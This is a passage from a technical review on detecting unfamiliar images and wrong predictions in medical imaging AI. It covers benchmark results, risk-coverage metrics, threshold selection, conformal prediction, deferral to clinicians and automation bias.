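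The other control changed the brightness of the region that the model uses. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on a chest X-ray, and added small squares to the test films. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.3 points of AUROC. The team then darkened the heart in every film to a third of its brightness and trained new networks. With these networks, Mahalanobis distance detected dark squares better, by 4.3 points. Whether bright or dark squares were easier to detect therefore depended on the features the network had learned.

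To find the cause, the researchers split the skin classifier's features into directions, ordered by how much ordinary photographs vary along them, and measured how well each direction separated similar from dissimilar artifacts. The directions that responded most to colour tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47). A black mark may therefore shift the features a long way, but in directions that Mahalanobis distance and similar scores largely discount.

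The researchers therefore used the colour charts to identify the five feature directions that responded most to colour, removed them, and tested the detectors on ink. This narrowed the gap between red and other ink for several but not all feature-based detectors, and took almost no extra computing time. But the method requires examples of artifacts in known colours, and the comparison in which removing five directions worked best used the same ink images as the test. Varying the colours of the training photographs was less reliable, narrowing the gap for some detectors and widening it for others. Strong variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

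These missed artifacts matter because the skin classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. The effect's implications for unseen diseases are less clear because the medical tests did not include any. A new disease often lies in the region that the model examines and may share that region's colour, which should make it easier to detect. But a disease could be missed for the same reason as black ink if it alters features of the image that also vary among ordinary patients.

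### A test with stents

Uncertainty is sometimes better than features for detecting something new. It did much better in a test that Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*. Their model takes a CT scan made without a contrast agent and generates the image that contrast would have produced, showing blood flow in the abdominal aorta. None of its training scans contained a stent, a tube that doctors insert to support a blood vessel.

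The test used 5,950 slices from 61 patients in five countries. Of these slices, 1,575 from 18 patients contained stents. Five of the six uncertainty methods generated 400 versions of each image, for example by leaving dropout on or varying the random noise, and measured how much each pixel varied across the versions. Their AUROC for stents ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the method and how the pixel values were combined. A feature-based nearest-neighbour detector reached only 0.43 to 0.44.

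The uncertainty methods probably worked because a stent lies inside the vessel the model has to draw, so it disrupts the task. The nearest-neighbour score may have responded more to differences between patients and hospitals, although Ou and colleagues did not investigate this. The highest uncertainty was not always on the stent, so the methods may partly have detected unusual anatomy around it. Only 18 patients had stents, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the stent from that of the anatomy.

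Ou and colleagues do not report sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the scores for slices with and without stents followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 would mean catching about 43% of the stent slices while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Many diseases also change an image less than a stent does, because a stent is metal and has sharp edges.

### An unseen disease can look like a known one

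Some unfamiliar diseases produce the same visible signs as familiar ones. If a rare rash looks like eczema in a photograph, its features will resemble those of eczema, and the model may label it eczema with high confidence. Better features can't help if nothing in the image distinguishes the two, and a doctor would need a biopsy or the patient's history to tell them apart.

Known diseases also resemble one another, so low confidence is a poor sign that a disease is unfamiliar. The skin classifier that Roy and colleagues trained without rare conditions was right on only 69% of common cases. Many familiar cases must therefore have been difficult for it, so an unfamiliar case with low confidence would not stand out.

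Large pretrained models have improved the detection of unseen diseases but not solved it. The image-text models that Ju and colleagues tested stayed below an AUROC of 80% for unseen diseases, even after further training. Kahya and colleagues' pathology detector did better on rare lung cancers, but it may have partly detected differences in slide preparation. The comparison of 40 detectors excluded large pretrained models because their training data probably included the public test images or similar artifacts.

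### When an "abnormal" label catches an unseen disease

A hospital may not need an OOD detector to catch a new disease. A model trained to separate normal from abnormal images could label an image of the disease "abnormal" without identifying the disease, and a doctor would then look at the image. This is the best argument that missed near-OOD cases matter less than one would expect from the AUROCs.

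Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2020) tested this idea directly in *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*. They trained a model on about 250,000 chest X-rays from India, a set that excluded all known cases of tuberculosis and contained no COVID-19. They then tested it on two sets of X-rays for each disease. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published predictive values, give the results at the more sensitive of two thresholds.

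| Test set | AUROC | Films with the disease flagged | Films without the disease flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, first set | 0.95 | about 90% | about 21% |
| Tuberculosis, second set | 0.97 | about 98% | about 37% |
| COVID-19, first set | 0.68 | about 97% | about 93% |
| COVID-19, second set | 0.65 | about 91% | about 89% |

The tuberculosis results support the argument. Tuberculosis often causes shadows, cavities or fluid, and the model's training data included similar changes from other diseases. The model could therefore recognise the film as abnormal without identifying their cause. However, Nabulsi and colleagues had used tuberculosis and COVID-19 cases to set the thresholds, as part of a sample of 200 cases from each setting.

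For COVID-19, the model flagged nearly every film, so its high sensitivity tells us little. The researchers attribute the low AUROC to the fact that many patients with COVID-19 have a normal chest X-ray and many who tested negative had some other abnormality. Those other abnormalities make the test unfair to a model that looks for any abnormality, but they can't explain all the false alarms. In the first set, the model flagged 93% of the films without COVID-19, but only 25% of those films showed another finding, so at least two thirds of them were flagged despite having no finding.

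Shi and colleagues tested the same argument on a model that had learned "no disease" and three specific diseases. On films that showed only unseen diseases, its AUROC for separating any disease from none was 0.937, compared with 0.957 for a model trained on all the diseases. The small difference suggests that the model still ranked most of these films as more abnormal than healthy ones. But AUROC doesn't measure how many the model would miss at a threshold set for the known diseases. Shi and colleagues warn that such a model may wrongly report "no disease", which could delay treatment. The six unseen diseases were also fairly common, and some, such as fluid in the lungs, can look like the known ones.

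The argument fails for models whose "normal" label has a narrower meaning. Gutbrod and colleagues found that their Alzheimer's classifier's outputs for the "cognitively normal" class were nearly the same on familiar scans as on scans of people with strokes. A model that only distinguishes two types of lung cancer has no "normal" or "abnormal" label.

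## Detecting shifted images versus detecting wrong predictions

Shift detection looks for images unlike the training data, while failure detection looks for wrong or clinically unacceptable outputs on any image. Most of the benchmarks described so far test shift detection, so they credit a detector for flagging an unusual image even when the model gets it right. Wrong answers harm patients, and a model can also give them on ordinary images.

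Suppose a hospital sends a model 1,000 images, 200 of which come from a new scanner. The model errs on 20 of those 200 and on 40 of the other 800.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Familiar images | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

A perfect shift detector flags all 200 shifted images, which catches 20 of the 60 errors but also withholds 180 correct answers. Of the remaining answers, 5% are wrong, compared with 6% without a detector. A perfect failure detector flags only the 60 errors and leaves all 940 correct answers. The model errs twice as often on images from the new scanner, but most errors still occur on familiar images because there are four times as many familiar images.

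An OOD benchmark scores a detector only on how well it separates the first row from the second. If the detector flags one of the 40 errors on familiar images, that counts as a false alarm.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction between novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines novelty rejection as declining to predict where there was little or no training data, and ambiguity rejection as declining where the correct label is unclear. Failure detection is broader than either, because a model can also be wrong about a clear, familiar image.

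### Selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

A failure detector gives each answer a confidence score, and the system withholds answers below a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = accepted answers ÷ all images

selective risk = wrong answers among those accepted ÷ accepted answers

Take five images with these invented scores:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
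|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

With the threshold at 0.65, the system accepts four of five answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 25%. With the threshold at 0.85, it accepts two answers, one of them wrong, so coverage is 40% and selective risk is 50%. Plotting these points for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. With a good score, risk falls as the system accepts fewer answers. Here it rises between these two points because the model was very confident in one of its errors.

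The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk. In the example, the risks after accepting one, two, three, four and five answers are 0%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 40%, which average 30%. A perfect score would rank both errors last, lowering the average to 13%. For software that outlines organs, researchers usually replace "wrong" with 1 − Dice, so that a slightly poor outline counts as a small error.

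Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. If the first two images in the example swap places, the average rises from 30% to 50%, although only one pair changed order. They suggest dividing the accepted errors by all images instead of by accepted answers. The same swap then raises the average from 20% to 24%. When they ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the top three differed between the two measures on five of the datasets.

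### The case for detecting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they spotted unusual inputs did not identify the one best at catching errors.

When a model is used at a new hospital, all of the scans are technically out-of-distribution, but the model may fail on only some of them. A perfect shift detector would flag every scan and make the model useless there. It is also unclear what a shift detector should flag, since no one can say exactly how much blur or how old a scanner makes an image "shifted". It is usually clearer whether a diagnosis is wrong, although doctors can disagree about that too.

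### The case for detecting shifts

The main argument for shift detection is that a hospital knows a model's accuracy only on the kinds of image used to test it. In the example above, the model was right on 90% of the 200 shifted images, but the hospital could not know this until someone checked them. Until then, it had no good reason to rely on any of the model's answers, including the 180 correct ones.

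The failure detector's developers also tested it on familiar images, so a high confidence score on an image from a new scanner may not mean the same thing as it does on a familiar one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from the European aviation safety agency that similarly treats monitoring a model's input and monitoring its output as separate tasks.

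Shift detection is also easier to set up than failure detection. To test a failure detector or choose its threshold, developers need images on which experts have identified the model's errors. A good model makes few errors, so experts have to check many predictions to find enough of them.

If a model has to name the disease in an image and that disease was absent from its training data, every label it can give is wrong, so detecting the shifted image also detects a wrong prediction. The two goals conflict mainly under covariate shift, where the model may still be right.

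### Comparing scores on the same errors

Two studies tested these arguments with classifiers in 2022. The first, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. Three datasets held tiny images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal CT. The others held higher-resolution chest X-rays, breast ultrasound images and retinal photographs. The test images mostly resembled the training images, although the colon tissue came from different clinics.

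Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting wrong predictions, and none consistently beat the simplest, the softmax probability of the predicted class. The alternatives included dropout, ensembles, a distance computed from the network's features and a second network trained to predict the first one's confidence. Repeating most of the comparison with two other network designs led to the same conclusion. Several of these methods had detected unfamiliar images well in earlier studies, so doing well at that task was a poor guide to how well a method would catch ordinary errors.

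Softmax was hard to beat but not good enough to rely on. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was above 0.75 on every dataset, but when it wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers, it missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) called for a common test for methods of misclassification detection, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation. Researchers in all four fields claimed to be making classifiers safer, but each field used its own measures and rarely compared its methods with those of the others. OOD researchers tested almost entirely on new classes, while the other fields used mostly familiar images. The paper proposed that all four fields report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on the same range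 of images, including familiar ones, corrupted ones, new variants of known classes and new classes.

One comparison of methods for detecting wrong predictions covered six datasets, one of them medical. Softmax confidence, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. Mahalanobis distance, a leading OOD method, did better on several tests with new classes but generally worse elsewhere. On the medical dataset, which contains tissue from several hospitals, its area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) under a shift was 9.5%, compared with 6.3% for softmax confidence from the same type of network.

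Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax confidence less useful for detecting wrong predictions. When a network's confidence is very high, the computer may round several different probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On familiar tissue images, storing the logits with 16-bit precision lowered one network's AUROC for detecting errors from 96% to 89%. The researchers recommend 64-bit precision.

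The two teams disagreed about how to score the results. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided risk-coverage curves because a more accurate model gets a better curve even if its confidence scores are no better. An ensemble, for instance, makes fewer errors than a single network, but in their tests it was not consistently better at recognising its own errors. Jaeger and colleagues answer that a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the extra errors are easy to detect. A hospital choosing between complete systems should use the risk-coverage curve, because it shows how many errors will get through, but it can use AUROC to compare detectors for a model it already has.

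### Agreement between outlines

Failure detection works differently for segmentation, in which the model outlines an organ or tumour. The network gives a probability for every pixel, and a detector has to combine millions of these into one score for the scan. Averaging the uncertainty of all the pixels works badly because pixels along the edge of an organ are always somewhat uncertain, so a large organ can raise the average by its size alone.

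A better way is to use an ensemble, in which each network draws its own outline and the detector averages the Dice scores between every pair of outlines. Suppose three networks outline a prostate. The first two outlines nearly coincide, with a Dice of 0.96, while the third has a Dice of 0.62 with the first and 0.60 with the second. The average is 0.73, a sign that at least one outline is wrong.

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with others on CT and MRI scans. The tasks included outlining brain tumours, the heart, the prostate, COVID-19 damage in the lungs, and kidney tumours. Most of the test sets contained a realistic shift, such as scans from other manufacturers' machines.

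Pairwise Dice between ensemble members was the best method overall, and pairwise Dice between repeated runs of one network with dropout was a close second. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, the ensemble method lowered the AURC by more than 0.1 compared with the average pixel uncertainty of a single network, which means that the accepted outlines had a Dice more than 0.1 higher, averaged over all thresholds. Part of this gain came from the ensemble's better outlines rather than from better detection of poor ones.

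Among the methods Zenk and colleagues tested, Mahalanobis distance was the best at separating shifted scans from familiar ones on most datasets, but it was not among the best at finding failures. One reason is that the model failed on many of the kidney scans, which contained no deliberate shift and so gave a shift detector little to detect.

A detector that relies on agreement between networks can also miss errors, because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. On one kidney scan, all five networks outlined tissue outside the kidneys, so the detector passed the scan. *AdaSwitch3D*, a study of breast tumours on MRI from several centres, found this problem more often. Its method compared two models and frequently missed severe failures because the models agreed. Catching most failures would have meant reviewing nearly every scan.

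### A test on 500 liver scans

In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested six failure-detection scores on a model already in use at a cancer centre in Texas to outline the liver, for example to measure its volume before surgery. The model is an ensemble of five networks trained on different parts of a set of 2,840 scans, so comparing their outlines required almost no extra computing.

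The team used one routine scan per patient, in three groups:

- 400 patients, for setting the thresholds
- 400 other patients from the centre's own records, for the internal test
- 100 patients scanned at 69 sites in seven countries, for the external test

One radiologist with seven years of experience judged the outlines in the first group. An outline counted as a failure if at least 10% of the liver slices needed editing. For the two test groups, this radiologist, a second radiologist and a researcher in interventional radiology each rated the outlines from 1 to 5. By majority, 13 outlines failed in the internal test and 5 in the external test.

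Bennett and colleagues also introduced a variant of pairwise Dice that compares surfaces instead of volumes. It uses surface Dice, the share of surface points that lie within a set distance of the other outline, here 2 mm. Suppose one network outlines a liver of 1,500 ml and another outlines the same liver but leaves out a 60 ml piece. Their volume Dice is still 0.98, but their surfaces may lie centimetres apart around the missing piece.

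For each score, the team chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in the first group.

| Score | Failures caught, internal (of 13) | Specificity, internal | Failures caught, external (of 5) | Specificity, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 7 | 80% | 2 | 52% |
| Energy | 4 | 85% | 0 | 60% |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 2 | 96% | 1 | 83% |
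| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 | 63% | 5 | 54% |
| Pairwise Dice | 11 | 77% | 5 | 76% |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 | 88% | 5 | 77% |

Surface agreement detected all 18 failures. The three scores that use only the model's output did poorly, although softmax had been hard to beat in classification. This is probably because the model's confidence is high across most of a CT scan, so a missing part of the liver barely changes a score for the whole scan.

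The detector caught every failure but also raised many false alarms. At 88% specificity, it flagged about 46 of the 387 good internal outlines along with the 13 failures, so about one flag in five was a real failure. The proportion was similar in the external test. The reviewer would still have needed to check only about 59 of the 400 internal scans.

The perfect sensitivity is based on only 18 failures, and a detector that misses 15% of failures would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. The test failures may also have been unusually clear. In the first group, which had 52 failures, the best threshold for surface agreement was equivalent to catching about 76% of failures at 88% specificity. The single radiologist who judged that group would have failed 10% of the internal test outlines and 12% of the external ones, whereas the majority vote failed 3% and 5%. The vote probably removed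 borderline cases, which are harder to detect.

The study also shows that a change of hospital can be a poor predictor of failure. The external scans came from 31 scanner models, yet readers gave their outlines an average rating of 4.49, compared with 4.47 for the internal scans. A detector that flagged every scan from an unfamiliar site would have flagged all 100 external scans, although 95 had acceptable outlines. The failures were mostly related to the patient's anatomy. The most common was an outline that left out part of an enlarged left lobe, and others involved large cysts, widespread tumours or a swollen stomach.

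### Why a good shift detector can miss errors

Developers try to make models ignore harmless changes such as a new scanner. If they succeed, images from a new scanner may still be far from the training data even though the model's error rate stays the same.

Uncertainty scores have the opposite bias. Li and colleagues looked at familiar photographs that contain several objects, so more than one label could be right. Classifiers were uncertain about them, and uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A shift detector should not flag these ambiguous images, but a failure detector should, because the model is more likely to get them wrong. Li and colleagues also point out that disagreement within an ensemble shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar.

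Prostate MRI offers a clear example of an image shift that is a poor predictor of errors. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scans from one hospital and tested it on 86 scans from five others. Three of the five placed a receiver coil in the patient's rectum, which changes how the scan looks, while the training hospital placed its coil on the body. The model's average Dice scores at these three hospitals were 0.18, 0.63 and 0.89.

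Such large differences between hospitals can make a detector look better than it is. If a test mixes scans from several hospitals, a score that only singles out the hospital with the lowest Dice will put many of the worst outlines at the top of the list, even though it may not separate good outlines from bad ones within any single hospital. Joham and colleagues therefore scored each detector both on the mixed scans and within single hospitals. The table shows how far each detector's AURC exceeded that of a perfect ranking, in hundredths of a Dice point, so lower is better. The first four rows use distances computed from the features of a general image network.

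| What the score measures | All hospitals mixed | Within each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Whole image with the outline drawn on it | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Only the area inside the outline | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| That area, with the outline drawn on it | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Only the shape of the outline | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Agreement within an ensemble | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The distance became useful once it described the model's answer and not just the scan. The simplest version measures a few properties of the outline, such as how round and flat it is, and compares them with those of correct outlines. It did about as well as ensemble agreement on these scans, and it works even if a vendor gives the hospital only the finished outline. The shape score clearly beat the best score from the image network when all hospitals were mixed, but within each hospital the differences among the last three rows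 are within the margin of error. The shape method would probably do worse on tumours, which have no standard shape.

### When to use both

A hospital needs shift detection for types of images the model has not been tested on, and failure detection for the rest. If perfect versions of both ran on the 1,000 images in the first example, the system would withhold the 200 shifted images and the 40 errors on familiar ones. It would catch every error, but it would also withhold 180 correct answers that a perfect failure detector alone would keep. Withholding all the shifted images is reasonable while the model's accuracy on the new scanner is unknown. Once staff have checked enough of those images and found the accuracy acceptable, the hospital can stop withholding them and rely on failure detection.

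The same uncertainty estimates can help detect both shifted images and wrong predictions. In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, a network outlined structures on prostate MRI scans, with dropout left on to measure its uncertainty. The average uncertainty over the whole scan separated all the shifted scans from the familiar ones. On familiar scans, staff could then use the uncertainty at individual pixels to find parts of the outline that were likely to be wrong.

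Combining two failure scores can also help when an ensemble takes too much compute. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) used a single network to outline brain tumours. One score was the network's entropy. The other was how much the outline changed after the feature statistics that reflect the scan's visual style were replaced with those of training scans. The two scores caught different failures, and averaging their rankings worked better than either score alone.

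Neither kind of check replaces the other. Before the liver test, Bennett and colleagues removed scans that showed only part of the liver or were unsuitable for diagnosis, so their results don't show whether five networks would disagree about such scans. The surface score's specificity also fell from 88% on the centre's own scans to 77% on those from elsewhere. A shift detector can therefore warn a hospital that the threshold of its failure detector may no longer suit the images it receives.

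## Setting the threshold and handing images to people

A detector only produces scores, so a hospital has to choose the score at which it flags an image and decide what staff should do with flagged images. Both decisions depend on how common unsuitable images are.

### How rarity limits the value of a flag

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 images are unsuitable, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

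| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable images | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Suitable images | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are correct (27%). That is acceptable if a flag just means a technician looks at the image for a minute. Flagging lowers the share of unsuitable images among those that reach the model from 2% to 0.2%.

Now suppose the detector has to find a disease that was absent from the training data and appears in 10 of every 20,000 scans. The same detector flags 9 of those 10 scans and about 1,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A real detector would probably do worse, because few detectors come near 90% sensitivity for unseen diseases.

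The general formula, where π is the share of unsuitable images, is:

precision = π × sensitivity ÷ (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

When π is small, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the sensitivity. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an example from the detection of AI-generated pictures. If 1% of pictures were AI-generated, one detector would have a precision of 57% and an ensemble of detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. In the scan example, a stricter threshold that caught only 5 of the 10 diseased scans but cut false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision from 1% to 5%.

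### Choosing a threshold

The simplest method is to fix the rejection rate on familiar images. Developers score familiar images that they kept out of training, then set the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. They need no unsuitable images, and the hospital can predict its workload. However, the method doesn't show how many unsuitable images the detector will catch. It is also imprecise with a small set. With 200 images, the true rejection rate could easily be from 3% to 9%.

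Developers who have some unsuitable images can use them to adjust the acceptance rate. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tried rates from 95% to just under 100%, in steps of 0.2 percentage points. For each detector, it kept the rate that gave the fewest false alarms while missing at most 0.25% of abnormal tissue in a validation set. Setting a separate threshold for each class of tissue gave the best results, which makes sense if some classes naturally vary more than others. A pathologist who inspected the false alarms found that most were at tissue edges or covered only a fraction of a cell nucleus.

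Youden's index is another common rule, and Bennett and colleagues used it for their liver outlines. It selects the threshold with the highest value of:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This gives a point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity, however rare unsuitable images are. The hospital can avoid this problem by deciding how many false flags are as bad as one miss, then picking the threshold with the lowest weighted total of false flags and misses. The table compares two thresholds for the clinic with 20 unsuitable images per 1,000, counting each false flag as 1.

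| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 95% | 97% and 89% |
| Youden's index | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Misses per 1,000 images | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| False flags per 1,000 images | 49 | 108 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 89 | 120 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 249 | 168 |

Youden's index is higher at the lower threshold, but that threshold does less harm overall only if a miss is at least 42 times as bad as a false flag. For a disease seen once in 2,000 scans, a miss would have to be about 1,700 times as bad. The ratio is hard to agree on because a miss may mean a repeated photograph or an untreated cancer.

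### Why thresholds drift

A threshold suits only the images and the model version for which developers chose it. Suppose that the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve and that 5% of them exceed the threshold. If a new scanner raises every score by half a standard deviation, 13% will exceed it, and if it raises them by a full standard deviation, 26% will. A similar shift may explain why Bennett and colleagues' liver detector raised more false alarms on scans from other sites.

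Scores can also fall, which is more dangerous because staff soon notice many false alarms but don't notice when the detector stops flagging images it should. An updated model can move scores in either direction because it computes different features and logits from the same image. Developers therefore have to set the threshold again for every new version, even a more accurate one.

### Conformal prediction

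Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one diagnosis, the system returns a set of possible diagnoses, and the guarantee concerns how often the set contains the correct one. For a target of 90%, the usual version works like this:

1. Developers collect labelled images that the model did not train on, for example 99 of them. This is the calibration set.
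2. For each image, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th of the 99 as the threshold. In general, with n images and an allowed error rate α, they take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, the system includes every diagnosis whose score would not exceed the threshold.

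If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. An image with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for tuberculosis and 15% for no disease gets the set "pneumonia or tuberculosis". The system could answer alone when the set contains one diagnosis and pass the case to a doctor when it contains several or none.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new image of the same kind as the 99 calibration images is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce large sets. By the same argument, a threshold chosen this way for an OOD score wrongly flags at most 10% of familiar images on average, but the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar images.

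The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new image and the calibration images could swap places without changing the probabilities, as they could if all were drawn at random from the same source. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations are "all too common". An image from a new scanner breaks the condition, and so does an image of an unseen disease, in which case no prediction set can contain the correct diagnosis. Conformal prediction therefore can't replace a shift detector.

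A change in how common each disease is also breaks the condition, even if every image looks familiar. Suppose the sets contain the correct answer for 95% of patients with a common disease but only 50% of those with a rare one. If 10% of patients have the rare disease, the sets contain the correct answer for 90.5% of patients overall. If 40% have it, that figure drops to 77%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed when the mix of diagnoses in a test set changed, and also when the images themselves shifted. It recommends collecting a new calibration set for each new setting.

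*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several repairs. Developers can give more weight to calibration images that resemble those at the new hospital, calibrate each patient group separately, or keep updating the threshold during use. These all need data from the new setting, so they can help after a hospital changes its scanner but not with a single strange image. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), updating the threshold restored overall coverage after a severe shift but made the prediction sets much less informative.

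### What to do with a flagged image

The right response depends on the fault and on whether a doctor would have read the image anyway.

| Response | Suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a new image | The image is poor and the patient is still there | The next attempt fails for the same reason |
| Show the answer with a warning | A doctor reads every image | The doctor follows a wrong answer |
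| Withhold the answer | A doctor reads every image | Staff take the missing answer to mean "normal" |
| Defer to a person | The software normally decides alone | The case waits, or nobody follows it up |

Showing an answer with a warning keeps information that withholding it would lose, such as signs of serious disease in a blurred photograph, but withholding protects the doctor from a misleading suggestion. Triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans, is the clearest example of the risk of a missing answer. The US rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) bars such software from removing any case from the reading queue, so a scan still waits its turn if the software withholds its answer. This is safe only if doctors don't take the lack of an alert as a sign that the scan is normal.

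Deferral requires people with time to review the flagged images. If a specialist spends five minutes on each of the 67 images flagged in the first example, the review takes more than five and a half hours per 1,000 images, and nearly three quarters of that time goes to false flags.

### Learning when to defer

Unlike a fixed threshold, CoDoC takes clinicians' accuracy into account when deciding which cases to defer to them. Google DeepMind (2023) and Google Research developed the system, which learns from past cases that have a confidence score from the diagnostic model, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis. For each range of confidence scores, it compares how often the model and the clinicians were right, and it defers new cases to clinicians in the ranges where they did better.

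CoDoC's developers calculated that on UK mammograms it would produce 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people, with a third opinion if needed, and would miss no more cancers. It would also cut clinicians' workload by 66%. These results came from stored records, and Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical.

CoDoC uses the model's confidence score, not the image itself. If an unfamiliar image produces high confidence, as images of pig operations did in Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark, CoDoC will treat it like any other confident case, so it needs a separate check for unsuitable images.

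Another way to choose cases for review is to find those where the model and a person disagree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested AI in place of the second of two mammogram readers, with people still settling disagreements. After disagreements were settled, sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers, within the study's margin. This arrangement can catch a confident error by the model if the human reader disagrees. It saves less work than CoDoC because a person still reads every image.

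### How clinicians respond to wrong answers and warnings

When a detector misses an unsuitable image, the doctor sees a wrong answer with no warning. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show how harmful this can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

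| Readers' experience | Correct ratings | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were wrong more often than a good product's would be, and readers might have learned to notice a real product's errors over time. Still, even very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

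Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

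A general warning may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A warning on a particular image might work better, because it tells the doctor where to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, offers some support for this. The AI's output was unstable in 45.8% of the cases where it misled examiners, so a warning triggered by instability might have caught those cases, though the study did not test one. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also recommends showing confidence measures, but notes that their effect on trainees still needs a long-term study.

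Warnings could also make doctors less careful with unflagged images, just as a few staff at the Danish general practices left quality checks to their software. If a detector flags 67 images in 1,000, a doctor may start to assume the other 933 are safe, although 2 of them are unsuitable and the model can also be wrong about suitable images.

Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the AI marked many tumours that were not there. Radiologists seemed to double-check both its positive and negative suggestions, which took extra time.

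### Whether flags fall unevenly on patient groups

With a single threshold, a detector can wrongly flag one group of patients far more often than another, even when the overall rate is on target. Suppose it wrongly flags 30 of 900 patients in one group and 20 of 100 in another. The overall rate is the intended 5%, but the group rates are 3.3% and 20%. Patients in the smaller group would wait longer for a result or make more repeat visits.

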